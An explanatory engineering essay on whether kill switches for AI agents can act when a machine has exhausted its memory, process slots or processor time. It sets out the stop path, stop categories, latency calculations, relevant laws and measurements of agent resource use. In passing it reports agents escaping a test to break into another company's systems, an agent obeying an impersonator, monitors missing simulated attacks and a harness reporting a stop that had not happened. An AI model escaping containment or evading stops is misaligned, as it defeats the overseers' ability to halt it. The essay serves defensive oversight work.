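# Stopping AI agents when the machine has run out of memory or processing time

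## What a stop mechanism needs in order to act

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to run a command, edit a file or open a web page. People stop agents for ordinary reasons, such as a change of plan or a rising bill, and for urgent ones, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. Software has to receive the stop order and act on it, which takes memory, processor time and usually a network connection. Agents use the same resources. A machine reaches resource exhaustion when a request for memory, processor time, a process slot, disk space or a connection fails or waits indefinitely. A stop function that worked in a demonstration on a machine with spare memory may fail under these conditions.

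When a machine runs out of memory or processing time, it raises the question of whether a stop mechanism can act at all. This is separate from whether a model is disposed to comply with an order to halt, which safety researchers call corrigibility. Experiments such as *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measure corrigibility by sending a halt notice in the middle of a task and watching for further commands. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) traces the idea of a kill switch to emergency-stop buttons and reactor scram rods in industrial control, where the means of stopping a process are outside it.

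The two questions are separate because a model only produces text. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that a model instructed to send an email emits a request, and the email leaves only when the program that holds the account executes that request. The program is conventional software, and Perez concludes that conventional measures (revoking a credential, closing an account, severing a connection) will halt it whatever the model produces. This conclusion holds only if the measure itself can run, which an engineer has to consider even though a legal argument can leave it aside.

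Some evidence suggests that stops are often missing because technical capacity is lacking. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. These figures cover technical obstacles in general, so they don't show how often stops failed for lack of memory or processor time.

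### The parts of an agent

The harness is the program around the model. As *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes it, the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in the reply, returns the results, and repeats this loop until the task is done. Each of these actions is a tool call. In the coding agents that *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes, the harness starts a new process for every tool call inside a container, which is a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. These processes vary widely in how much memory they use. A compiler may take gigabytes, while reading a file takes almost none.

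An agent can also start work that runs entirely outside its own machine. This work may be done by a sub-agent, which is a second agent that the first one launches, with its own harness and its own exchange with a model. It may also be a remote job, which is any other task the agent starts on another computer, such as a long build on a rented server.

The running example here is a coding agent on a machine with 16 GB of memory and eight processor cores. An engineer has asked it to repair a faulty program. The harness runs in a container, and each run of the program's tests is a tool process in the same container. Two sub-agents work on other machines, one on the documentation and one on an alternative repair. The model runs on its provider's servers, and the harness reaches it over the network. A supervisor, which is a separate program that watches the agent and can order or carry out a stop,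 runs on the same machine as the harness but outside the container. The engineer can also log in from elsewhere and type a stop command. The container has no memory limit. Because of a mistake, one test run keeps loading data until the machine has only a few megabytes of memory left.

### Processes, memory, turns and locks

What happens next depends on a handful of things that every operating system does.

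A process is a running program with its own region of memory. It contains one or more threads, which share that memory. Each thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor core can run independently. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, keeps a record of every process and thread and limits how many can exist. A process slot is a free place under that limit. The kernel must find a slot, and memory for its records, before a new program can run its first instruction.

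A machine with eight cores can run eight threads at once. When more are ready, the kernel's scheduler makes them take turns. If eighty threads of equal priority are ready to run, each gets about a tenth of a core, so a check that needs 10 milliseconds of processor time takes roughly 100 milliseconds. A low-priority thread may wait much longer.

A program allocates memory by obtaining it from the kernel. When little is free, the kernel may delay the program while it clears out data it can do without, refuse the request, or kill a process to recover its memory. On Linux, the out-of-memory (OOM) killer does this last job. Programs allocate memory constantly, often without their programmers noticing, such as when they open a file, compose a log line, or accept a connection. Linux also commonly grants a request without assigning physical memory until the program first writes to it, so a program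 can run into a shortage at a line of code that doesn't request memory.

Threads that share data protect it with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time while the others wait. When memory runs out, a lock can keep the stop routine from acting. Suppose a test run has used up the memory, and a thread in the harness is waiting for memory while holding the lock on the list of running commands. The stop routine needs that list to know which processes to kill. Memory will be freed only when the test run ends, but the stop routine can't kill the test run until it reads the list, so both threads keep waiting even though neither has malfunctioned.

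A signal is a notification that the kernel delivers to a process. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, the usual way to send one is the "kill" command. O'Reilly's *Process Control and Deletion* calls the name a misnomer, since the command only sends a signal. The receiving program can catch or ignore any signal except two, one that ends the process and one that suspends it. Only the process's owner, the administrator, the kernel or the process itself may send it a signal, so a supervisor running under the wrong account cannot stop the agent. Catching a signal means running a routine inside the receiving process, and that routine needs processor time and any memory and locks its code uses.

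### The five links of the stop path

The stop path is everything that must work between the decision to stop and the agent's last effect on the world. In practice, it is hard to separate from the observation that prompts the decision and the check that follows. With those included, the path has five steps, each of which uses some resource.

| Link | In the running example | What it consumes |
|---|---|---|
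| Detect | The supervisor reads the machine's memory figures every few seconds | A turn on the processor, memory for the readings, a connection if they go to a screen elsewhere |
| Decide | A rule in the supervisor, or the engineer, orders a stop | Processor time, any lock on the supervisor's own records, a connection if a person or a second model must answer |
| Deliver | The order reaches the harness, the test run and both sub-agents | A login session, a process slot and memory for the command, a connection to each remote machine |
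| Carry out | The harness makes no more tool calls, and the running processes end | Processor time, plus the memory and locks that the stop routine uses |
| Verify | Somebody confirms that no process, sub-agent or remote job is still working | A process slot for the program that lists processes, disk space for the record, a connection to each remote machine |

Detection can fail without any visible sign. If the supervisor gets no processor time, the engineer's screen keeps showing its last reading, which dates from before the shortage and looks normal.

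Deciding whether to stop varies more in the time and resources it needs than any other step. A rule such as "stop when less than 500 MB is free" takes almost no time to evaluate, while a person needs minutes and a working connection. In some designs, a second language model reviews the agent's conduct and orders the stop. This adds a model request, which is subject to any delay at the model provider. When a local relay answered every model request with an overload error, Joshi's harness retried for about 260 seconds before giving up, in each of three runs. A reviewer with the same retry rules would delay a stop by more than four minutes under those conditions.

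Even delivering a stop command takes resources. Bash, a program in which many engineers type their commands, has "kill" built in, although a separate program of that name would do the same work. The help text in Apple's copy of the source code explains that once a user has reached the limit on processes, "you don't have to start a process to kill another one", and Bash 5.2 gives the same reason in slightly different words. The precaution helps only someone who already has a shell open on the machine. An engineer who must first log in needs processes for the session, and a supervisor that launches "kill" as an outside program needs a process slot for it. According to IBM's documentation for its own shell, if the system has too few resources to create another process, the command ends, and the user should find out why the creation failed and contact the system administrator. An urgent stop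 does not allow time for that.

A harness can also receive a stop order and mishandle it. Joshi lists a known fault in which the order arrives while the harness is waiting to retry a model request, and the harness treats the order as a failure.

How much memory and processing time a stop needs depends on the kind of stop. In a graceful stop, the agent's own software notices the request, tidies up and exits, so the stop needs whatever that software needs to run. A forced stop comes from outside the agent's software and needs less because it doesn't rely on that software's cooperation, though the kernel still has to do some work to dismantle the process. Either kind may have to happen in several places. Perez counts at least six sites at which someone can halt an agentic system: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model,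 the computing hardware beneath them, and the power supply. A halt at one site leaves work running at others. If the provider's servers stop answering, the harness keeps running, along with the tool calls the model has already issued. If the harness's server shuts down, a person or another program can restart the harness on a different server.

A stop mechanism needs to verify that a command has ended, because a harness can report a stop while the command is still running. Joshi's harness, Crewroom, did this in a mode that performs a single task and exits. After a Ctrl-C (the keyboard's interrupt) during a 30-second command, Crewroom immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The harness exited about 30 seconds later with a success code. This happened in all three runs. In a related test, the harness reported that a command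 had exceeded its 3-second limit, but the command kept running, completed its side effect and held up the agent for 45 seconds. By contrast, when the harness's own process died, the command died with it in all three runs.

These results come from one desktop harness, which its builder tested without a second rater, and Joshi does not attribute them to any shortage. They matter here because they show that a harness's own report is weak evidence of a stop even in good conditions. Stop latency, the time from the stop command to the agent's last effect, was about 30 seconds on a path where, judging by the record, there was none. A better check has to look at the processes themselves, so it needs a process slot, memory and processor time when these are hardest to get.

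### Whether exhaustion stops the agent as well

If an agent is a single process on one machine, has stalled completely, and has nothing pending elsewhere, the shortage itself stops the agent for as long as the stall lasts. A machine with no memory for a stop command has none for the agent's next command either. The coding agent in the example is a different case.

Its two sub-agents run on other machines, where memory is plentiful, so they keep calling the model, editing files and publishing changes while the first machine is at a standstill. Remote jobs also continue, as do the messages, orders and database changes that Perez says remain after any halt at a single site. The shortage on the 16 GB machine can even make matters worse, because it has disabled the harness that started the sub-agents and would normally pass on a stop command to them.

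On an exhausted machine, the stop mechanism may run out of resources before the agent does, because the agent already holds its processes, memory and connections. A test run that occupies 12 GB can keep writing to a database over a connection it opened an hour ago, but the engineer's stop command still has to obtain a session, a process slot and memory. Processor time can be similarly uneven. If the agent has eighty busy threads and the supervisor has one, all with equal priority, the agent gets eighty turns for each one the supervisor gets, so it keeps running, though slowly. The agent and the stop mechanism may also depend on different resources. A harness at the process limit can still exchange text with the model over an open connection when no one can start a program to interrupt it.

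A shortage can end after the stop command has failed, leaving the agent free to continue. Suppose the engineer types the command five seconds after memory runs out. The shell cannot create a process, so the command fails, as in IBM's message. Four seconds later the OOM killer removes the faulty test run, freeing nearly all of the 16 GB. The harness records a failed test, sends the result to the model and starts the next tool call. The agent resumes because harnesses retry after a failed tool call, but the stop command was tried only once and left no record on the machine. Unless the order is stored somewhere the shortage cannot affect, or a program repeats it until a check succeeds, the engineer has to notice that the agent is running again and reissue the command.

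## Deciding what must stop, how fast and in what state

Whether the engineer's stop command failed depends on what somebody had promised it would do. "Stop the agent" doesn't specify whether the two sub-agents must stop too, how long the stop may take, whether a file may be left half-edited, or whether the promise still holds when the machine has no free memory. A usable requirement specifies all four in terms a tester can check.

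It should also name the people and programs that may order a stop. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger copied the owner's display name and gave an agent orders. The agent obeyed, erasing its files, handing over its administrator rights and shutting down. An identity check guards against this, but if the check must contact a login server, stopping the agent depends on that connection too.

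### Which parts must halt

*The Law of Stop* identifies six sites of intervention, which make a good starting list because a halt at each one ends different work. For the coding agent, the differences are as follows.

| Site | What a halt there ends | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Replies from that model, once its developer withdraws it | The test run, and the harness, which may switch to another model |
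| Interfaces to tools and services | New calls to outside services, once someone revokes the credentials | The test run, edits to local files, and jobs that those services have already accepted |
| The server that runs the harness | The harness and the test run | Both sub-agents and any remote job |
| The servers that run the model | Replies to the harness, the sub-agents and the provider's other customers | The test run and any other tool process |
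| The computing hardware | All computation on the chips concerned | Work on every other machine |
| The power supply | Everything on the machines it feeds | Work elsewhere, and the effects of messages already sent |

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft called "Agent Kill Switch". An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. In the running example, it would cut the agent off from outside services, but the test run could keep filling memory because that needs no credential. At the hardware level, the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 a chip that works only with a valid authorisation. Versions of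 this exist, but the think tank thinks they would need to be made harder to get round.

Nobody controls all six sites. According to Perez, an agentic system's developer, deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it. The engineer in the example can shut down the container and revoke the sub-agents' credentials, but has no access to the provider's servers. A requirement should name each part and the person or program able to stop it.

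The list of what must stop has to include work that the agent has already handed to somebody else. European financial regulators dealt with this problem in algorithmic trading, where a program can leave hundreds of orders waiting at an exchange, and those orders may execute after the program has stopped running. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (RTS 6) supplements MiFID II, the EU's directive on financial markets. Its Article 12 requires firms to have a "kill functionality", which it defines as the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues to which it connects. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

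The equivalent for an agent is a record of every sub-agent, remote job and scheduled message, with a way to cancel each one, stored outside the machine that may run out of memory. Cancelling does not undo completed actions. The trading kill function leaves completed trades in place, and no stop mechanism can recall an email that has reached its reader.

### What state it should stop in

A safe state is the condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. An escalator is generally safe once it stands still, but a chemical plant may not be. Perez explains that heat, pressure and reactive chemicals stay contained while the process runs normally but can escape if it halts suddenly, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed order.

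IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop removes power from the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop brings them to rest under control and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings them to rest under control but leaves the power on, for example so that a motor can hold a load in position. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows categories 0 and 1 but not category 2. Under this standard, a single human action starts the emergency stop, which overrides all other functions.

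The stop categories have rough equivalents in software. Killing the agent's processes at once, or cutting the machine's power, resembles category 0. Asking the harness to finish its current write and exit, then killing whatever remains after a deadline, resembles category 1. Suspending the processes resembles category 2. Suspension frees the processor, but it is a poor response to a memory shortage because a suspended test run still occupies its 12 GB.

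For an agent that writes files, category 1 with a short, fixed deadline usually fits best. A few seconds are enough for the harness to finish writing a file or reverse an incomplete database change. After the deadline, killing the agent immediately is normally less harmful than waiting, since an engineer can restore a damaged file from an earlier version. The deadline matters most in a shortage, because the harness may never get the memory it needs to tidy up, and a requirement to "stop cleanly" with no deadline would let it wait forever.

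If the agent moves machinery, the right stop category depends on the machine. Cutting the power to a robot arm may drop whatever it is carrying, and a heavy saw blade keeps turning for some time unless the motor brakes it, so category 1 is often right. Category 0 suits equipment whose brakes engage when the power fails. Killing the agent performs neither kind of stop, because it only ends the flow of commands, and the arm may carry on with the last one it received. The machine's own controller has to perform the stop, both when somebody presses the button and when commands stop arriving.

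Process plants commonly have an automatic shutdown of this kind, in which a loss of power or signal drives the plant towards its safe state. Perez describes this as dominant industry practice rather than a requirement of the relevant standard. Software can apply the same principle with a lease, which is a permission that expires unless it is renewed.

### How fast it must stop

The time available to an agent after something goes wrong is the sum of the steps in the stop path:

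T = detect + decide + deliver + carry out

Verification comes after the agent's last action, so it adds no damage, but nobody can rely on the stop until verification is complete. Suppose the supervisor takes up to 5 seconds to notice the fault, the engineer up to 20 to decide, the order 1 second to arrive, and the processes up to 10 to end. The agent can then run for up to 5 + 20 + 1 + 10 = 36 seconds and, at 2 actions a second, take up to 72 actions. If both sub-agents act at the same rate for the same time, the three together can take up to 216.

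Stop latency is measured from the stop command, so it covers only the last two steps. In this example it is 11 seconds, or 22 actions per agent. A supplier who quotes only stop latency leaves out the first 25 of the 36 seconds.

An engineer can consider both the number of actions and the harm each might do. Seventy-two edits in a repository with a full version history are a nuisance, while 72 payments may be intolerable. If a rule makes the decision in a tenth of a second, the total time falls to 16.1 seconds and the number of actions to about 32. Limiting the agent to one action every 2 seconds leaves the total time at 36 seconds but reduces the number of actions to 18.

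Real decisions can take far longer than 20 seconds. If a second language model must approve the stop and retries for 260 seconds, as Joshi's harness did, the total becomes 276 seconds, or 552 actions. OpenAI changed its response procedure after July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios reports that a monitoring system now alerts staff to apparently dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the decision takes the full 30 minutes and the other steps are unchanged, the total is 1,816 seconds, or 3,632 actions.

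Half an hour may still be enough for harm that builds slowly. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The procedure also makes pausing the default, which limits how long people can spend on a step they might otherwise prolong.

Some faults never reach the decision because nobody detects them. In a test of Anthropic's monitoring that Axios describes, the monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. For an attack that nobody detects, the first term in the sum has no upper limit, so the other three don't matter.

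Delivery time can also have no upper limit on an exhausted machine. The 1 second in the example comes from a machine with memory to spare. If the order has to wait for a process slot and nothing limits the wait, delivery might take ten minutes, which would make the total 635 seconds and the number of actions 1,270. But ten minutes is only a guess, and a larger guess would be no safer. Unless delivery time is limited, the total has no upper limit, however carefully someone measured the other steps. A low average delivery time doesn't help either, because a runaway agent is one of the likelier causes of the shortage that delays the order.

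One remedy is to limit the wait and then switch to a route that does not need the missing resource. Suppose a small controller on separate hardware allows 15 seconds in total for the stop command to be delivered and executed. If it has no confirmation by then, it cuts the machine's power, which takes at most 5 seconds. The timer must run on the controller, since a timer on the exhausted machine might never fire. The controller should also treat a missing memory reading as an alarm, and order the stop itself if the engineer hasn't answered within 20 seconds. The worst case is then 5 + 20 + 15 + 5 = 45 seconds, or 90 actions, whatever the state of the machine's memory. This limit applies to only one machine, so the sub-agents need their own.

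### Which shortages the promise covers

A stop that works in one shortage can fail in another. A supervisor that has reserved memory for itself may still be unable to start a program when every process slot is taken, and one that needs neither may stall because it writes a log entry to a full disk before it acts. The requirement should name each shortage it covers. For the coding agent, it might read:

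> Within 45 seconds of a fault on the agreed list, the harness, its tool processes and both sub-agents have ended or can no longer act. Every file in the repository is either the old version or the complete new one. The only remote jobs still running are those on a written list of jobs that may finish. This holds when the machine has no free memory, process slot, processor core or disk space, when it has no network connection, and when it has several of these shortages at once. Nothing restarts the agent until the engineer permits it.

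The last sentence follows the practice for machinery, where releasing the emergency-stop button must not by itself restart the machine. It covers the case where the out-of-memory (OOM) killer has ended the shortage and the agent carries on.

Writing down the conditions reveals requirements that cannot be met. If the network is down, for example, the engineer's order cannot reach the machine. Either a local program must have authority to stop the agent without that order, or the requirement must explicitly exclude that case.

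### Whether the missing part is legal or technical

Organisations may lack a working stop because nobody built one or because nobody had the authority to use it. Perez's incident analysis tries to separate these explanations using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 entries to develop the coding scheme and left them out of the analysis. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently recorded what stopped each system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

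The two models agreed on what stopped the system for about 80 percent of the remaining incidents, and on feasibility for about 60 percent. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules fixed beforehand. A check of 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed led to corrections in five.

The system was stopped in 241 incidents, only 32 of them by a technical cut-off that acted in real time. In the rest, companies withdrew products, platforms cut off access, or agencies or courts ordered the stop. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, Perez judged that a stop was possible but did not exist. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology.

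The step from "no usable stop" to "the missing element is legal" is open to dispute, as Perez largely acknowledges. No figure exists for how often the models agreed on it, because the coding recorded the distinction only after the disagreements had been resolved. The result also depends on how Perez classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes. Perez counted them as legal gaps, reasoning that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. But the same coding scheme records that reliably screening such content in advance is not technically feasible, and a reader who gives that more weight would classify many of these incidents as technical gaps.

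The finding that a means of stopping existed is also difficult for an engineer to rely on. It is based on published accounts of incidents, and nobody tested the means on an overloaded machine. A company counts as having the technology if it can withdraw a product under normal conditions.

Among agentic systems the balance is reversed, with 30 technical gaps and 5 legal ones. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, so there is very little evidence about systems like the coding agent.

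### What laws and official guidance require

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, have a stop button or equivalent that halts it in a safe state. The provider must build this capability, and the deployer must assign the overseers. The article sets no time limit, does not define the safe state, and does not mention shortages of memory or processor time. A provider whose stop button fails whenever memory runs out would struggle to argue that the overseer can interrupt the system, though this is an interpretation of the text. Article 15 is slightly more relevant to such shortages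 because it requires resilience against errors and faults, which backup or fail-safe plans may provide, but it does not apply this requirement specifically to the stop button.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, suspend or terminate users' access, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, carry out the order and confirm that it had done so. The department would then verify this by audit, remote data or inspection. This verification is worth copying because it does not rely on the company's own report.

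The bill's text dated 13 July 2026 is much less precise about the stop itself. A company must report an incident within 15 days and has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of an order, but the bill sets no limit in seconds or minutes for halting a system and does not address exhausted resources. It also excuses a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, which could cover a shutdown that failed for lack of memory. The gradual measures it suggests include reducing a system's computing power. This lowers the number of actions per second, but it may also slow a graceful stop, which needs processor time to finish.

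The duties would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so they would not cover the engineer's supervisor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill, H.R. 9917, was with the House Homeland Security Committee and that its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the end of the session. It also reported that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

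Other American proposals deal with who may order a stop or how to keep track of agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two of them. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the national standards institute develop ways to discover and control agents.

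The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Its priorities for AI safety research include real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene while an agent is running. It describes itself as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, so it places no duty on anyone.

The trading rules come closest to requiring that a stop work under strain. Article 10 of RTS 6 obliges firms to test every year that their systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages that the firm handled in the previous six months. This makes overload part of the legal test, which neither Article 14 nor the US bill does, but it doesn't guarantee that a stop will work on a machine with no memory left.

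### How much weight a kill switch deserves

Supporters of the US bill argue that a shutdown capability is too important to be voluntary. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter points out that no law guarantees that the builders of the most powerful systems can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes human control. Another argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release them faster and win customers in markets where more is at stake.

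Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, ranks the kill switch much lower. In a November 2026 essay quoted in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he wrote that drivers do not count on the emergency brake as their "main source of protection". He wants developers to rely on engineered limits, continuous monitoring and stress tests of the controls. He says an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often fewer. TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026) reports his reasoning that models push towards their objective and will go through any gap in their boundaries, as water finds a crack in a foundation.

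Garman has a commercial interest in this view. At its conference the following week, AWS presented new products for controlling agents, including a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own identity and credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). His argument still fits the running example, because a memory limit on the container would have confined the faulty test run and left the rest of the machine enough memory to accept a stop command.

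Broad shutdowns can also disrupt more than they need to. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. The bill seems to take this problem into account, since it would have the department consider gradual measures and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Engineers can reduce the disruption by making the parts of an agent separately stoppable, so that they can end one faulty test run without shutting down every agent in the company.

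The stop is still necessary. Garman keeps the emergency brake as a last resort, and in many cars it works through its own cable, so it still holds when the main brakes have lost their fluid. Similarly, under ISO 13850 an emergency stop complements guards and other protective measures and never replaces them, yet European law requires one on most machines. Limits on memory and permissions should be funded first because they prevent more trouble. But a stop that people use only after those limits have failed will often have to work on a machine that has already run out of memory or processing time, so it needs the stricter requirement.

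## Finding out what an agent can exhaust, and how fast

The coding agent is required to be stoppable on a machine with no free memory, process slot, processor core or disk space. The faster the agent can use these up, the harder that requirement is to meet. If a shortage builds over an hour, a supervisor can order the stop while enough resources remain to carry it out, but if it builds in a second, the stop has to work during the shortage.

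### Which shortage breaks which link

Running out of memory can break any of the five links in the stop path, because they all depend on programs that allocate memory. Running out of processor time rarely breaks a link outright, but it slows all five, and a supervisor that reads the machine's figures on a timer starts to miss readings.

A shortage of process slots mainly affects delivering a stop command and verifying that it worked. A supervisor that is already running can still end a process with a direct system call, which doesn't need a new slot.

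File handles are easier to overlook. The kernel gives a program one for each file or network connection it opens, and limits how many a single process and the whole machine can hold. A test run that never closes its files normally reaches its own limit first, which doesn't affect the supervisor. If many processes together reach the machine's limit, the supervisor may be unable to open the file of memory figures it uses to detect a shortage, or the connection it needs to deliver a stop order to a sub-agent.

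A full disk can delay a graceful stop, because the harness may try to save its work before it exits. It can also leave no record for verifying the stop. Connections run out when the machine has no free port or the service at the other end refuses more. The stop order then can't reach the sub-agents, and nobody can confirm that they have ended.

The last resource is API quota, the number of requests or tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text) that a model provider allows an account in a given period. If a second model has to approve the stop and shares the agent's account, the agent can use up the quota the second model needs to make that decision. Once the quota runs out, the harness can't call its own model either, but the test run continues.

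### What AgentCgroup measured

*AgentCgroup*, published in February 2026, provides the closest measurements for an agent like the one in the running example. It covers 144 runs of software engineering tasks, all with Claude Code as the harness. Of these, 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor, and the other 33 used Claude Haiku 4.5 in its provider's cloud on a subset of the same tasks. Each task ran in its own container on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory, and the researchers recorded processor and memory use once a second. They set no resource limits, so the figures reflect unrestricted use.

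The harness used a steady 185 MB, approximately. Almost everything above that came from tool calls, which typically raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB before it fell back. In the most extreme task, on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB. Memory changed by up to 2.9 GB within one second, and the paper puts the fastest change at 3 GB/s. Bursts lasted one to two seconds and were rare. Only 1.7 to 3.8 percent of the one-second intervals showed a change of more than 100 MB, so an engineer could watch such an agent for several minutes without seeing its peak memory use.

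Past behaviour predicted the next burst poorly. Test commands and Git commands go through the same shell tool, yet with Haiku the 95th-percentile memory spike from tests was 518 MB, while Git operations averaged 13.5 MB. The number of exchanges with the model was almost unrelated to peak memory. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

Agents also fell into retry loops, running the same test command three or more times in a row, in 28 of the 33 Haiku tasks (85 percent) and 108 of the 111 GLM tasks (97 percent). The longest loop had 56 repeats. Unreleased memory accumulated from one attempt to the next, reaching 502 MB in the worst case. Each attempt then starts with more memory already in use, so a test run that fitted in memory the first time may not fit the fifth.

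Average processor use was 13.2 percent of one core with Haiku and 7.6 percent with GLM. A single agent of this kind is far more likely to exhaust a machine's memory than its processor time.

One reading a second is coarse for bursts that last one or two seconds. It misses any spike that rises and falls between readings, so real peaks may have been higher and growth faster. However, the paper reports changes in memory use, and some of the fastest may have been releases rather than growth. So 3 GB/s is a reasonable planning figure, though it is not a confirmed filling speed or an upper limit. All the data come from one machine, one harness and one set of coding tasks, with models older than those now in use.

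### How far the figures apply elsewhere

Coding agents can use much less memory. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports average peaks of only 9 to 156 MB across three coding benchmarks. It measured the tool containers without the harness, and some of the tasks were short programming exercises, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Its web-search agents held about 13 GB, and agents that answered questions from a document index held up to 99 GB. Memory use in those two kinds showed almost no bursts, because the index and the software libraries stay in memory. A stop mechanism on the same machine as one of these agents may have little memory available from the start.

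Choi and colleagues also sent many requests at once to a 24-core machine. Most task types kept every core busy at between one and four new requests a second. At the lowest rate they tried, one request every two seconds, one coding benchmark wrote about 200 MB/s to a disk with a maximum of 207 MB/s. Even if a disk in that state has plenty of free space, a stop routine that must write a file or load a program from it has to wait for other disk operations.

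The pattern of long quiet periods and short bursts also appears outside the AgentCgroup experiment. Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, saw it in 100 agent containers on a commercial platform, but they had only one reading a minute, so they can't show how fast the bursts rise. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TideSand*, took readings every 250 milliseconds with newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Peak processor use was 4 to 25 times the mean, depending on the workload. When they put more agents on one host than it could serve at their peaks, the processors stayed at 100 percent for about an hour. Several agents on one machine can therefore exhaust its processor time even if each is idle most of the day.

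Spikes also exceed what informed people expect. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, comes with a recommended amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure errors ended 5.8 percent of tasks when the system killed any container that exceeded the recommendation. The share fell to 2.1 percent with three times the recommended memory and to 0.5 percent with no cap. On one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-analysis packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution.

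### Why a monitor reacts too late

AgentCgroup describes three mismatches between agents and the controls operators already have. One is granularity. Operators set limits for a whole container, but an agent's needs change with every tool call. A limit set at peak use leaves over 90 percent of the allocated memory unused, and a limit set at average use kills ordinary test runs. Another is adaptability. Some systems forecast demand from past runs, then kill and restart whatever exceeds the forecast. An agent's past runs predict little about its next one, and killing the agent destroys the context it has built up with the model. Someone who wants to stop the agent can usually accept that loss, so adaptability matters less for a stop than for everyday operation.

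The mismatch in responsiveness affects how quickly an agent can be stopped. A memory monitor such as systemd-oomd, a standard component on many Linux systems, runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. Before it can act, the kernel must detect that processes are waiting for memory and signal the monitor. The scheduler must then run the monitor, which must decide what to do and write an instruction to a control file. The paper estimates that this cycle takes tens of milliseconds, by which time the burst has passed or the kernel has already intervened.

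That estimate alone doesn't prove the point, because a burst lasts one to two seconds and, at 3 GB/s, uses only 150 MB during a 50-millisecond delay. The bigger difficulty is that the signal appears only once processes are already waiting for memory, when little may be left. The monitor then needs memory and processor time from the same exhausted machine, and the figure of tens of milliseconds assumes it gets processor time promptly.

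A monitor that takes readings on a timer has a further delay, which an engineer can calculate:

time to exhaustion = amount free ÷ (rate of use − rate of release)

If memory use grows by 3 GB per second, 3 GB of free memory runs out in one second. If the supervisor takes a reading every 10 seconds and this burst begins just after one, the next reading is due nine seconds after memory runs out. If the burst begins at a random moment, there is a one in ten chance that a reading falls within that second. Otherwise, the supervisor can't detect the burst until after the failure, assuming it can still take a reading.

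More frequent readings help only if the supervisor also acts early enough. It has to order the stop while the remaining memory will last until the agent's processes have ended:

memory free when the stop is ordered ≥ rate of use × (time between readings + decide + deliver + carry out)

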